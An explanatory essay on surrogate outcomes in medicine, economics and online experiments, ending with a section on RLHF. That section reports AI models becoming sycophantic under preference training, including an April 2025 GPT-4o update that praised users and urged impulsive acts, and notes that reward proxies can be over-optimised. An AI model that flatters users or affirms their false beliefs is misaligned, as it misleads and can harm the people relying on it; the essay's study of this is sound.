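A heart attack often damages the heart's muscle and electrical system, which can cause extra beats that come before the heart has filled with blood. As *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* explains, these beats can turn into a chaotic, fatal rhythm. Survivors with extra beats were also more likely to die suddenly, so suppressing the beats with drugs seemed sensible, although nobody had shown that this saved lives.

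The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) enrolled heart attack survivors who had at least six extra beats an hour. Doctors first tried up to three drugs on each patient, and for 75 per cent of patients they found one that suppressed the extra beats. Only those patients were randomly assigned to drug or placebo, so the surrogate measure, extra beats, had already improved in everyone assigned to a drug. *Preliminary report* (1989) announced that the trial had stopped two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, after an average of ten months because more patients were dying on them than on placebo. In the final count, given by NEJM Journal Watch, 63 of 755 patients on these drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo.

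| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbed heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Other causes | 3 | 5 |
| All | 63 | 26 |

At the placebo group's death rate, about 26 of the treated patients would have died, so the drugs seem to have caused about 37 deaths. Fainting, heart failure and non-fatal rhythm disturbances were about equally common in both groups, so these other early signs did not reveal the danger.

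The result comes from heart-attack survivors. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors have often applied it, without direct evidence, to people with other kinds of heart disease.

### The surrogate paradox

Statisticians speak of a surrogate paradox when a treatment improves a marker, and a better marker goes with better survival, but the treatment itself costs lives. A simple causal diagram, in which each arrow means "causes", shows how this can happen:

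heart damage → extra beats

heart damage → death

drug → fewer extra beats

drug → fatal rhythm in damaged muscle → death

The first two arrows alone make extra beats a sign of danger, even if the beats are harmless. Suppressing the beats would then leave the damage and the risk unchanged. The last arrow runs from the drug to death without passing through the marker, which violates the surrogacy assumption. CAST's investigators did not know how the drugs killed. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* attributes the extra deaths to scars in the heart muscle and areas still short of blood.

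Extra beats may also cause some deaths, in which case suppressing them would prevent some. If doing so prevented one death per 100 patients, the drugs must have caused about six per 100 through the other path, because they raised deaths by about five per 100 overall.

The paradox can also arise without a second path, if a drug affects some patients differently from others. For example, a drug could lower a harmful marker by 10 points in 90 patients whose survival does not depend on the marker, and raise it by 20 points in 10 patients whose survival does. The average marker level would fall by 7 points, but more people would die. This is unlikely to explain the CAST result, because the drugs had suppressed the extra beats in every patient who was randomized.

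### Blood sugar and heart attacks

In the UK Prospective Diabetes Study, the benefit to patients outlasted the improvement in the marker. Between 1977 and 1991, researchers enrolled people newly diagnosed with type 2 diabetes. They assigned 4,209 of them either to conventional treatment, mainly a diet, or to intensive treatment with drugs. Most of the intensive group took insulin or sulfonylureas, pills that make the body release more insulin. Some overweight patients took metformin instead.

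After the trial ended in 1997, its doctors stopped trying to keep the two groups on different treatments and advised all the patients to lower their blood sugar as far as possible. *10-Year Follow-up of Intensive Glucose Control in Type 2 Diabetes* (Holman, Paul and colleagues, 2008) found that the gap in blood sugar between the groups had closed within a year. *Post-trial monitoring of a randomised controlled trial of intensive glycaemic control* (2024) then used health-service records to follow the survivors until 24 years after the trial.

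The table gives the reduction in risk compared with conventional treatment, counted each time from the start of the trial, with p-values in brackets.

| Treatment and outcome | End of trial | 10 years later | 24 years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin or sulfonylurea: heart attack | 16% (0.052) | 15% (0.01) | 17% (0.002) |
| Insulin or sulfonylurea: death | not significant (0.44) | 13% (0.007) | 10% (0.015) |
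| Insulin or sulfonylurea: small-vessel disease | 25% (0.01) | 24% (0.001) | 26% (under 0.001) |
| Metformin: heart attack | 39% (0.01) | 33% (0.005) | 31% (0.003) |
| Metformin: death | 36% (0.01) | 27% (0.002) | 20% (0.01) |

The estimated reduction in heart attacks on insulin or sulfonylureas was already 16 per cent when the trial ended and has hardly changed since. It became statistically significant because the number of heart attacks in the two groups had risen from 573 to 997 by the ten-year follow-up. Holman and colleagues describe the reduction as emerging after the trial, which could be mistaken for a delayed effect.

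The effect on deaths looks more like a real delay. By the end of the trial, 17.9 per cent of the patients on insulin or sulfonylureas had died, compared with 18.7 per cent of those on conventional treatment. Ten years later, the figures were 42.6 and 47.2 per cent.

The 24-year paper's conclusion that the benefits "showed no sign of waning" is a little too strong. The extra 14 years added only 21 per cent to total patient observation time, so the benefits could have faded somewhat in recent years without much change in the cumulative figures. Metformin's reduction in deaths did shrink, from 36 to 20 per cent, though these estimates are based on only 342 treated patients.

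Researchers call this persistence a legacy effect. One proposed explanation is that high blood sugar produces damaged proteins that build up in the body and clear slowly, so early blood sugar control has lasting effects. Holman and colleagues also suggest that the conventional group's later improvement in blood sugar took some years to reduce heart attacks. Soloway (2024) cautions that the two groups may have kept receiving different treatment after the trial, which could explain part of the result.

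Anyone who measured only blood sugar in 1998 would have forecast no lasting benefit. The difference in blood sugar between the groups during the trial was more informative, perhaps because the years spent with lower blood sugar mattered, much as years spent in a better neighbourhood did for children in Moving to Opportunity. But even that difference predicted the size of the benefit poorly. Metformin lowered blood sugar less than the other drugs did, yet its estimated effects on heart attacks and deaths were larger.

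Blood sugar was an even worse guide in other patients. In the ACCORD trial, doctors aimed for near-normal blood sugar in people who were on average 12 years older than the British patients and had already been treated for about ten years. The trial stopped after three and a half years because deaths were 22 per cent higher among the patients given this intensive treatment. Another large trial in older patients, ADVANCE, also lowered blood sugar and reduced small-vessel disease. But according to *The Legacy Effect in the Prevention of Cardiovascular Disease*, a six-year follow-up found no lasting benefit from the intensive treatment. Anyone who used the British results to forecast these trials would have been too optimistic about both, and would have expected a benefit in ACCORD, where deaths rose.

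### Cancer drugs and accelerated approval

In 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) created accelerated approval, which lets companies sell a drug for a serious disease based on its effect on a surrogate that is "reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit". The company must then run a confirmatory trial, and the FDA can withdraw the approval if the drug fails that trial. About four fifths of these approvals have been for cancer.

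Cancer trials rely mainly on two surrogates. The response rate is the share of patients whose tumours shrink by at least a set amount. Progression-free survival is the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies. Tibau, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, examined 102 uses of cancer drugs that went from accelerated to full approval. The accelerated approval was based on the response rate for 86 of them, and on a trial without a control group for 70. Because tumours rarely shrink by themselves, such a trial can show that a drug shrinks them, but it can't show how long the patients would have lived without the drug.

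Edward Cliff and colleagues at Harvard followed 46 accelerated approvals of cancer drugs, granted from 2013 to 2017, for at least five years, according to AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024). Confirmatory trials showed a clinical benefit for 43 per cent of them, but the FDA had given full approval to 63 per cent. The ASCO Post's *Fewer than half of accelerated approval drugs demonstrated benefit within 5 years* defines clinical benefit as longer survival or better quality of life. Another 22 per cent of the approvals were off the market, and trials of the remaining 15 per cent were still running.

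Tibau and colleagues covered a longer period, from 1992 to 2022, but included only drugs that won full approval. Of the 102 confirmatory trials, 34 showed longer survival. Only 35 reported on quality of life, and 14 of those found an improvement.

A drug may have a benefit that no trial has shown. In *Strength of Validation for Surrogate End Points*, Kim and Prasad (2016) searched for later results on 55 approvals, both accelerated and regular, that had rested on surrogates. Ten of the drugs had extended life, 15 had not, and for the other 30 it was unknown. Trials can also miss a real benefit if patients in the control group switch to the new drug once their cancer grows. Kim and Prasad doubt that this explains many of the failures, because switching was not significantly more common in the trials that found no survival benefit (8 of 15) than in those that found one (4 of 10). But with so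 few trials, the comparison could easily miss a difference.

### Why correlation across patients is not enough

Patients whose tumours shrink usually live longer than patients whose tumours do not. This pattern can appear even with a drug that extends nobody's life, so it does not prove that shrinking tumours extends life.

Suppose 50 robust patients will live 30 months and 50 frail ones will live 10 months, whatever treatment they get. A new drug shrinks tumours in 30 of the robust patients and 10 of the frail ones.

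| | Robust | Frail | Average survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour shrank | 30 | 10 | 25 months |
| Tumour did not shrink | 20 | 40 | 16.7 months |
| All patients | 50 | 50 | 20 months |

Patients whose tumours shrank lived more than eight months longer than the others, but the group as a whole lived 20 months, the same as it would have without the drug. Shrinkage was only a sign that a patient was more robust. Extra heartbeats after a heart attack were a similar marker, because they too were correlated with patients' risk of death.

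Researchers need many randomised trials to learn whether an effect on the surrogate predicts an effect on survival. They plot each trial's effect on survival against its effect on the surrogate, as Hart and colleagues did with early and adult effects for the 29 childhood programmes, and measure how closely the points follow a line. This trial-level correlation is 1 if the points lie exactly on a rising line and 0 if there is no linear relationship.

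Kim and Prasad looked for such evidence for the 55 approvals they studied. They classed a correlation of up to 0.7 as low and one of at least 0.85 as high.

| Best published evidence on the surrogate | Approvals |
|---|---|
| No formal analysis | 25 |
| Correlation with survival, but not between effects across trials | 11 |
| Trial-level correlation: low | 12 |
| Trial-level correlation: medium | 4 |
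| Trial-level correlation: high | 3 |

The FDA approved bevacizumab for advanced breast cancer in 2008 because it markedly delayed the cancer's progression. It withdrew that approval in 2011, after further trials found toxic side effects, no gain in survival and a shorter delay in progression than the first results suggested. Several studies had found only a weak relationship between effects on progression and effects on survival in that disease.

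The shrinking delay may be part of a wider pattern. Wallach, Ciani and colleagues (2018), in *Comparison of treatment effect sizes from pivotal and postapproval trials*, compared the trials behind FDA approvals with later trials of the same drugs. For yes-or-no markers, such as whether a patient responded, effects measured as odds ratios were on average 50 per cent larger in the approval trials. There was no such difference for markers on a continuous scale. The difference for yes-or-no markers is based on only 12 pairs of trials, but we would expect it if regulators tend to approve drugs whose early results were lucky.

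### Cancers in which the surrogate works better

Surrogates predict survival much better in some cancers. Mohr, Kurt and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting overall survival benefit in previously untreated, unresectable or metastatic melanoma*, pooled 24 trials in advanced skin cancer and found a trial-level correlation of 0.74 or 0.81, depending on the method. They measured effects as hazard ratios. A hazard ratio of 0.50 for death means that, at any given time, patients on the new treatment are dying at half the rate of the control group. Their fitted line is

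ln(hazard ratio for death) = −0.05 + 0.50 × ln(hazard ratio for progression or death)

where ln is the natural logarithm. If a drug halves the rate of progression or death, the line gives

−0.05 + 0.50 × ln(0.50) = −0.40

which corresponds to a hazard ratio for death of about 0.67, or a one-third reduction in the death rate. A weaker drug, with a hazard ratio of 0.80 for progression or death, gets a forecast of 0.85. Part of the early effect is lost, but by a fairly predictable amount.

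Mohr and colleagues then applied their method to three newer trials, and every forecast was within 0.05 of the actual hazard ratio. That is encouraging, but three trials is a small sample. Several of the researchers work for Bristol Myers Squibb, which sells melanoma drugs and would gain if regulators accepted the surrogate.

The relationship can be closer still in cancers that surgeons can remove. *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment* (Wheaton and Bujkiewicz, 2025) reviewed submissions to NICE, the body that decides which treatments the health service in England and Wales should pay for. One submission, for early lung cancer, reported a correlation of 0.86 across trials between effects on survival and effects on event-free survival, the time until the cancer progresses or returns or the patient dies.

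In another appraisal, of a drug given after surgery for melanoma, the company relied on earlier trials, which implied that a hazard ratio below 0.77 for recurrence or death would mean longer survival. The drug's hazard ratio was 0.57. Recurrence may be a better surrogate than growth on a scan because a cancer that returns after surgery is often no longer curable.

A close relationship in one setting does not justify using the surrogate in another. Kim and Prasad say that researchers need to check each combination of cancer, stage, type of drug and surrogate separately, but companies often don't. Of the 37 surrogate relationships that Wheaton and Bujkiewicz found in the submissions, 11 had support from randomised trials, seven from observational studies and 12 from clinical opinion. The submissions gave no evidence for the other seven.

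### What waiting would cost

The case for surrogates is that people die while researchers wait for survival data. Accelerated approval has brought important drugs to patients about three years sooner. One was imatinib, which transformed the treatment of a form of leukaemia.

*Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) studied about 179,000 patients on Medicare, the American public insurance for people aged 65 and over, who received a cancer drug under accelerated approval between 2012 and 2020, before its confirmatory trials were complete. It estimated that early access gave them 76,164 more years of life in total than waiting would have, or about five months each on average.

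The gain was spread unevenly, however. Three approvals, two for lung cancer and one for melanoma, accounted for 68 per cent of it. Fewer than half of the patients took a drug for a use in which it extends life, and 17 per cent took one for a use that later lost its approval. Early access cost Medicare an extra $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 per year of life gained. The cost per year gained was $26,000 for melanoma and $4.5 million for breast cancer.

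These estimates are rough because they come from a model that fits simple survival curves to trial results. Even so, banning approval on surrogates would probably have led to many deaths, mostly among patients who could have taken a handful of very good drugs. The programme's value therefore depends on how quickly regulators can distinguish those drugs from the rest.

### How well confirmatory trials have worked

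Tibau and colleagues found that 102 of the 166 accelerated approvals for cancer between 1992 and 2022 had become full approvals by August 2024, after a median of 3.1 years. Thirty had been withdrawn, after a median of 3.8 years, and 34 were still pending. In Cliff's study, the time to withdraw a drug without a clinical benefit fell from 9.9 years to 3.6 for approvals between 2013 and 2017.

Many confirmatory trials do not show whether patients live longer, because they use a surrogate again. Of 48 cancer approvals in Cliff's study that the FDA made permanent, 40 per cent relied on survival and 58 per cent on progression or tumour response. The FDA made one approval permanent even though the confirmatory trial was negative.

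The pattern is similar outside cancer. AJMC's *Concerns Persist Over Reliance on Surrogate End Points in FDA Accelerated Approvals* reports on 50 accelerated approvals between 2013 and 2024, for vaccines and for neurological, blood and other diseases. Nineteen had become full approvals, but ten of those relied on surrogate measures again, and seven used the same measure as the first approval. Only three had been withdrawn.

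Full approval took a median of 2.8 years when the confirmatory trial was already running at the time the FDA first approved the drug, and 5.6 years when it was not. Since December 2022, US law has let the FDA require that the trial be under way before first approval. Starting early also helps preserve the control group, because patients are reluctant to join a trial of a drug their doctor can already prescribe.

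Drugs that extended life also completed the process sooner, in 2.2 years compared with 3.7 for the others. Tibau and colleagues conclude that patients and doctors should treat a long delay as a warning sign.

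## Tests of predicting long-run trial results

Researchers can test a forecasting method without waiting years for a new trial by using trials that have already run for a long time. They hide the late results, forecast them from the early ones, and compare the forecasts with what happened. In the Riverside test, the forecast from six quarters of data was off by only 0.3 percentage points. The same forecasting method has been much less accurate in trials of other programmes.

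### Nine trials in poorer countries

*Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data* (Bernard, Lee and Wang, 2023) applied the surrogate index to nine randomised trials with results from 5 to 20 years after the programmes began. The trials include the deworming programme in Kenya, the grants in Uganda and the livestock programme in West Bengal, as well as cash for small businesses in Sri Lanka, payments for school attendance in Colombia and psychotherapy in Pakistan.

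The researchers used each trial's own control group as the source of the older records that the index requires, then compared each forecast effect with the effect the trial had measured directly.

On average, the forecast was about 0.05 SD too low, which is about half of the trials' average effect of 0.105 SD. The choice of statistical method made little difference, with average errors ranging from −0.049 to −0.059 across the five methods. An index built on a single early outcome did nearly as well as one that could draw on all of them.

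Individual forecasts were further off than this average suggests, because some were too high and others far too low. The typical error (the square root of the average squared error) was about 0.10 SD, as large as the average effect. The errors had a standard deviation of about 0.09 around their average of −0.05, so if they roughly follow a bell curve, almost three in ten forecasts were too high. The index is therefore not a reliable lower bound for any single programme, although Bernard and colleagues suggest treating it as a reasonable lower bound on the true effect.

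The index was more precise than the trials, with standard errors 52 per cent as large on average. This makes up for its errors only when a trial is small. If the trial's own estimate has a standard error of *s*, its average squared error is *s*², while the index's is roughly

0.10² + (0.52 × *s*)²

The index's figure is lower only if *s* is above about 0.12 SD, as it would be in a simple trial with fewer than about 280 people. A funder with a large trial should still wait for the late outcomes if it can.

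The test was easier than a real forecast in one respect, because the control group lived in the same place and years as the people whose outcomes the index had to predict, much as in the Riverside test. Researchers may also have chosen to follow the nine trials for a long time because their early results were promising. Bernard and colleagues think this could make the index look better than it would in a typical trial.

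### Why the forecasts were too low

The most likely explanation is that the surrogacy assumption failed, because the surveys did not measure some of the ways the programmes worked, such as by improving social skills. Omitting these effects leads to underestimates when they tend to work in the same direction as the measured ones, as seems plausible for programmes that help people in several ways at once.

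Bernard and colleagues also blame their prediction models, which pulled people's predicted outcomes towards the average. In the examples they plotted, a person whose outcome was 1 SD better than someone else's had a predicted outcome only about 0.12 SD better. But forecasts from weak predictors always bunch near the average, and this need not bias the estimated effect. Suppose test scores explain a tenth of the variation in adult earnings and luck explains the rest. Forecasts of people's earnings will then vary much less than their actual earnings. But if a programme raises earnings only by raising test scores, luck will be the same on average in the treatment and control groups, so the index will still give the right average effect.

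Errors in measuring the early outcomes are a better explanation, since they shrink the forecast, as in the formula from Lal and colleagues.

The nine trials give little basis for judging in advance which forecasts to distrust. The correlation between predicted and actual late outcomes ranged from 0.02 to 0.92, but forecasts of effects were no better in trials where this correlation was high. For example, a family's wealth may predict a child's earnings very well even if the programme doesn't change that wealth. A good fit in old records is therefore weak evidence that an index will forecast an effect well.

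The complexity of the programme may matter more. Predictions were off by an average of 0.059 SD for programmes with a single standard component, such as a cash grant or deworming pills, and by 0.107 SD for programmes with several components or components that varied between people. But the comparison covers only 16 treatments, and the difference is not statistically significant. It also disappeared within the two trials that tested both kinds of programme.

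Longer horizons went with larger errors, though chance could explain this as well. The fitted line is

average size of error = 0.010 + 0.009 × years between the last early survey and the final outcome

which gives an error of about 0.03 SD two years ahead and 0.10 SD ten years ahead. The data are consistent with no increase at all, and also with one about twice as steep.

### The right early outcome in Colombia

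Bernard (2020), in an earlier paper of the same title, studied only the Colombian trial, which paid secondary-school pupils in Bogotá for attending school. One version also offered $300 for finishing school and entering higher education. Among older pupils, the trial's own estimates of the payments' effects on college enrolment and graduation twelve years later ranged from about 1 to 4 percentage points.

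The index came close to these figures when it included records of who had entered college four years before the final measurement. When it used only school enrolment from two to four years after the payments began, it predicted an effect of almost exactly zero in every case. Adding data on who had repeated a year or dropped out did not help, and adding data on who had sat the school-leaving exam helped only slightly.

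Bernard summarises this as good performance over about five years and poor performance over about ten. We can't tell from this trial how much the number of years itself mattered, because the longer forecast also lacked the most useful variable. The shorter forecast also had an advantage because anyone who had entered college by 2012 had necessarily entered by 2016. College attendance was also one of the better early measures in Moving to Opportunity, where it too became available late.

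### Hundreds of experiments on online platforms

Technology companies can test forecasts on far more experiments than economists can, though over much shorter horizons. They run A/B tests, in which a random share of users gets a changed version of a service. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) examined 1,098 versions of the algorithms that personalise Netflix. It used the first 14 days of data to forecast the average effect over 63 days, with an index that relied on earlier readings of the same outcome.

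The team compared decisions based on the index with a hypothetical rule that Netflix would launch every version with a significant positive effect after 63 days. The decisions would have matched about 95 per cent of the time. Of the versions chosen using the index, 79 per cent also passed the 63-day test, and these made up 65 per cent of all the versions that passed. These percentages imply roughly the following numbers for every 1,000 versions.

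| | Passed at 63 days | Did not pass at 63 days |
|---|---|---|
| Index: launch | 62 | 17 |
| Index: do not launch | 34 | 887 |

So few versions passed that a rule of launching nothing would have agreed with the 63-day test about 90 per cent of the time, which makes the 95 per cent figure less impressive. The index never favoured a version that turned out to be significantly harmful, which is more encouraging. Zhang and colleagues calculate that Netflix could make up for the missed improvements by running 53 per cent more tests, which is feasible when each one takes two weeks instead of nine. A government that waits ten years to evaluate a preschool cannot make up for missed improvements in this way.

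Other companies report similar experience. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most said that effects seldom change sign over time, and that it is often hard to find a better predictor of the long-run effect than a simple early measurement of the outcome they care about. Some of this rests on the judgement of people who run the experiments, but some companies have also published figures. Microsoft, for instance, found no experiment in which a significant effect in one direction later became significant in the other.

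The exceptions often involve the quality of content. Facebook removed some of its quality controls, including one against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month, these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active.

Pandora, a music service, randomly varied the number of advertisements its listeners heard for 21 months. The effects after a year could be more than double those at two months. Researchers also estimated the long-run effects without using the random assignment, by studying how listeners' habits varied with the advertisements they happened to hear. These estimates were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign. Unmeasured traits, such as how much free time people have, can similarly bias a surrogate index built from ordinary records.

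For this reason, the workshop's participants generally preferred to use past experiments to learn how early effects relate to late ones. Sigerson and colleagues note that this requires a large and varied collection of long experiments, which few platforms have. Hart and colleagues had a small collection of this kind, covering 29 childhood programmes, and their estimate of the slope between early and adult effects was very uncertain.

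### Forecasting the world and forecasting an effect

Some people who forecast without a formal model have good records over long horizons, but mostly for state forecasts, which are about what the world will be like, rather than effect forecasts, which are about the difference an intervention makes. In West Bengal, households offered the livestock programme earned $680 a month after ten years, while the control group earned $497. A forecaster who predicted the $680 would have made an accurate state forecast, but would have had to predict the $183 difference to make an accurate effect forecast.

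Forecasting an effect can be easier or harder than forecasting a state. A forecaster who overlooks an economic boom that adds $100 to both groups' incomes will get both states wrong but the effect right. But small errors in opposite directions produce a large error in the effect. If the forecast is 5 per cent too high for the treatment group and 5 per cent too low for the control group, the forecast effect is $242, about a third too high.

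Success at forecasting the state of the world is therefore limited evidence of success at forecasting an intervention's effects. *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts* tested statistical models on ten economic variables. For variables that tend to return to a stable level, simple models were reasonably well calibrated 10 and 25 years ahead. Good calibration means that, for example, about 80 per cent of outcomes fall within ranges that were given an 80 per cent chance of containing them. The paper did not test forecasts of how a new policy would change any of these variables.

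Old state forecasts can also be hard to score because many were too vague to judge later, as the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving points out. A trial avoids most of this difficulty because its researchers define the outcome and the control group in advance.

### Forecasts by people

In *I will pay 30 superforecasters to make forecasts of long-run treatment effects*, on the funding site Manifund, Bernard proposed a way to test forecasts of long-run effects without waiting ten years. He chose seven trials that had been running for years but had published only early results, typically from about two years after the start. Forecasters would predict the 5- to 10-year results before they were published, and he could score the predictions within months.

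The resulting paper, *Forecasting Long-Run Causal Effects* (2024), collected 25,980 forecasts of short-run and long-run effects from 511 experienced forecasters, academics and members of the public. The experienced forecasters and the academics both did better than the public, but neither group consistently beat a set of simple benchmarks.

The experienced forecasters' best guesses were no closer to the results than the academics' were, but the forecasters did better on the log score, which is the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what actually happened. Suppose two people both guess an effect of 0.10 SD, and the true effect is 0.20 SD. Their guesses are equally wrong, but if one gave a 20 per cent chance to effects around 0.20 SD and the other gave 1 per cent, their log scores are −1.6 and −4.6. Scores closer to zero are better, so the rule penalises the overconfident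 forecaster heavily.

All three groups were overconfident, though the experienced forecasters were less so than the others. Their advice is therefore more useful to a funder for judging how badly a programme might turn out than for choosing between programmes by expected effect.

Randomly chosen participants also received advice on good forecasting practice, details of the programme or information about the local setting. There was no evidence that any of these improved accuracy. Averaging several people's forecasts seemed to help. But the large number of forecasts is less informative than it looks, because they covered only seven trials. If one programme did unexpectedly well, most participants would have been wrong about it, so seven different trials might have produced a different ranking of the groups.

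People have done better at predicting effects that researchers mostly measure soon after a programme starts. In *Forecasting Social Science*, DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) examined forecasts for 100 research projects. The average forecast was too high but quite predictive of the actual effect. Academics were slightly more accurate than others, though expertise in the particular field did not help. People who were more confident in their forecasts tended to be less accurate.

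The overestimates can be large. *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (2022) describes a trial of text messages encouraging vaccination, in which behavioural scientists expected the average message to produce 4.5 extra vaccinations per hundred people, but the trial found 2.1. The surrogate index usually underestimates effects instead, but it starts from an early effect that a trial has already measured, while the scientists had no results to work from.

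### Forecasts by AI models

Language models can now forecast many trial results with fairly small errors. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave several models the plans that researchers had registered before their studies and asked the models to predict the size of each effect. To keep the models from recalling or looking up the answers, she used only results first made public after each model's knowledge cutoff and did not let the models search the web.

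The most recent model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, answered 862 questions about 21 papers. The table compares its errors, in SD, with the errors from always predicting the average effect in the other papers.

| | GPT-6 Astra | Average of other papers |
|---|---|---|
| Median error | 0.053 | 0.082 |
| Mean error | 0.098 | 0.122 |
| Mean squared error | 0.021 | 0.035 |

The mean is well above the median because the model's predictions were far off for a minority of effects. The model still had 40 per cent less squared error than the simple average. Vivalt also compared the model with forecasts from older collections of similar development programmes, adjusted for the size of their effects. The model's squared error was again about 40 per cent lower, but with so few papers this could be due to chance (p = 0.12).

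Most of the models were also well calibrated. For five of the six, between 75 and 83 per cent of results fell within the range the model had given an 80 per cent chance of containing them. The models gave wider ranges for the effects they predicted less accurately, so a funder could use the width of the range to decide where a new trial would be most informative. The people in Bernard's study were overconfident, but they forecast different trials, so the two results can't be compared directly.

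These figures do not show how well AI models forecast effects a decade ahead. Vivalt's main results combine outcomes measured at different times, and her sample includes survey experiments, a three-month trial of AI help with drafting patents and a two-year trial of AI tutoring in schools. A study of AI forecasts by Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues, which she also cites, covered mainly survey experiments.

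Famous old trials such as Perry and GAIN would be poor tests of a model's forecasts, because their late results have been public for years and may be in its training data. New follow-ups of older trials would be better tests. For example, Miller and Verma's planned follow-up of Creating Moves to Opportunity could test forecasts of effects up to seven years after the programme, if someone collects the forecasts before the results come out.

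## Learning from human feedback, an alignment method nearly ten years on

Most AI alignment methods are too new for anyone to have followed their effects for long. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people prefer, is an exception. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published its modern form in 2017, and five years later it helped produce ChatGPT. The early results were good, and developers still use the method. But it can make models flatter their users, and alignment researchers disagree about whether it has made AI safer overall.

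### How people's choices train a model

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, a number that measures how well the model did. In a video game, the points can serve as the reward, but nobody knows how to write a formula that measures how well a robot scrambled an egg. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) warned that a robot trained on a simple formula would often score well without doing what people wanted. They connected this to the wider worry that AI systems might pursue the wrong objectives, and proposed learning the reward from people's choices.

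Developers of language models usually begin by fine-tuning the model on good answers written by people. The model then writes several answers to the same prompt, and people say which they prefer. From these choices, developers train a second model, the reward model, to give every answer a score. The scores have to fit the choices under the formula

probability that people prefer A to B = e^(score of A) / (e^(score of A) + e^(score of B))

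If A scores one point more than B, people should choose A about 73 per cent of the time, or about 62 per cent if the lead is half a point.

Finally, developers train the main model by reinforcement learning, using the reward model's scores. They usually add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. The score is only a proxy for what people want, and answers can get worse if training pushes it too high.

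The reward model greatly reduces human work. In the 2017 experiments, people compared video clips one or two seconds long, covering less than 1 per cent of what the system did. With 15 minutes to five hours of this feedback, the system learned most of the games and simulated robot tasks it was given. It also learned to do a backflip, for which nobody had a reward formula, from about an hour of feedback.

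### InstructGPT and ChatGPT

OpenAI then applied the method to GPT-3, its largest language model at the time. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired 40 people to write and compare answers, and called the resulting models InstructGPT (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). The raters preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion weights to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

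The size of the effect depends on the comparison. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 85 per cent of the time, but only 71 per cent of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. They preferred InstructGPT to a model fine-tuned only on people's written answers 73 per cent of the time. That last figure comes closest to the effect of the feedback stage alone, though InstructGPT had also learned from more human data.

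InstructGPT also made up information less often than GPT-3 when a task required sticking to a given text, doing so in 21 per cent of its answers compared with 41 per cent. It produced about 25 per cent fewer toxic answers than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful, but was no less biased. People who had supplied no training data liked it about as much as the original raters did. Still, Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they had aligned the model with the preferences of a specific group, mostly their raters and researchers, and not with human values in general. They also noted that it could miss false premises in instructions.

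ChatGPT followed in late 2022, trained by almost the same method, and had an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, recalls that many companies still doubted they needed RLHF and thought fine-tuning on good answers was enough. But by late 2023, some training on preferences had become standard. A simpler technique, Direct Preference Optimization, helped by training the main model on people's choices without a separate reward model.

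### Models that flatter their users

Chatbots trained this way tend to agree with users even when the users are wrong, a fault researchers call sycophancy. *Towards understanding sycophancy in language models*, first published in 2023, found it in assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The models admitted to mistakes they had not made, gave biased feedback and repeated users' errors. A likely cause is that human raters tended to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, even after the researchers accounted for truthfulness.

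Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how a small bias among raters can become a large one in the model. Suppose a user states a false belief, and every answer that agrees with it gets one score while every answer that corrects it gets another. Their equations then reduce to

new odds of agreeing = old odds × e^(*β* × score gap)

where *β* is the training pressure, meaning how strongly training favours a high score over staying close to the starting model. The score gap is the score for agreeing minus the score for correcting. The table applies this to an invented model that agrees with the false belief 20 per cent of the time before training.

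| Training pressure (*β*) | Raters prefer agreement 62% of the time | Raters prefer agreement 38% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 29% | 13% |
| 2 | 40% | 8% |
| 4 | 65% | 3% |

So RLHF can reduce flattery as well as increase it, depending on what raters reward. To see which is more common, Shapira and colleagues took many prompts containing a user's mistake and used public reward models to score 64 answers to each that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the prompts. Selecting high-scoring answers increased flattery on those prompts and reduced it on the others. Across all the prompts, a model was more sycophantic after RLHF than before it.

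The best-known failure came in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version praised users, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In *Lecture 9*, Lambert gives the example of a user who reported feeling like both a god and a prophet. The model called this "incredibly powerful". OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday and began withdrawing it the following Monday.

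OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. The new model did well in OpenAI's standard tests and in a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and launched the update because users liked it.

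User ratings may be especially prone to this problem. Shapira and colleagues suspect that raters favour agreement most when they wrote the prompt themselves, because they may share any mistake in it. They have not tested this, but it would apply to every thumbs-up in ChatGPT, where users rate replies to their own prompts.

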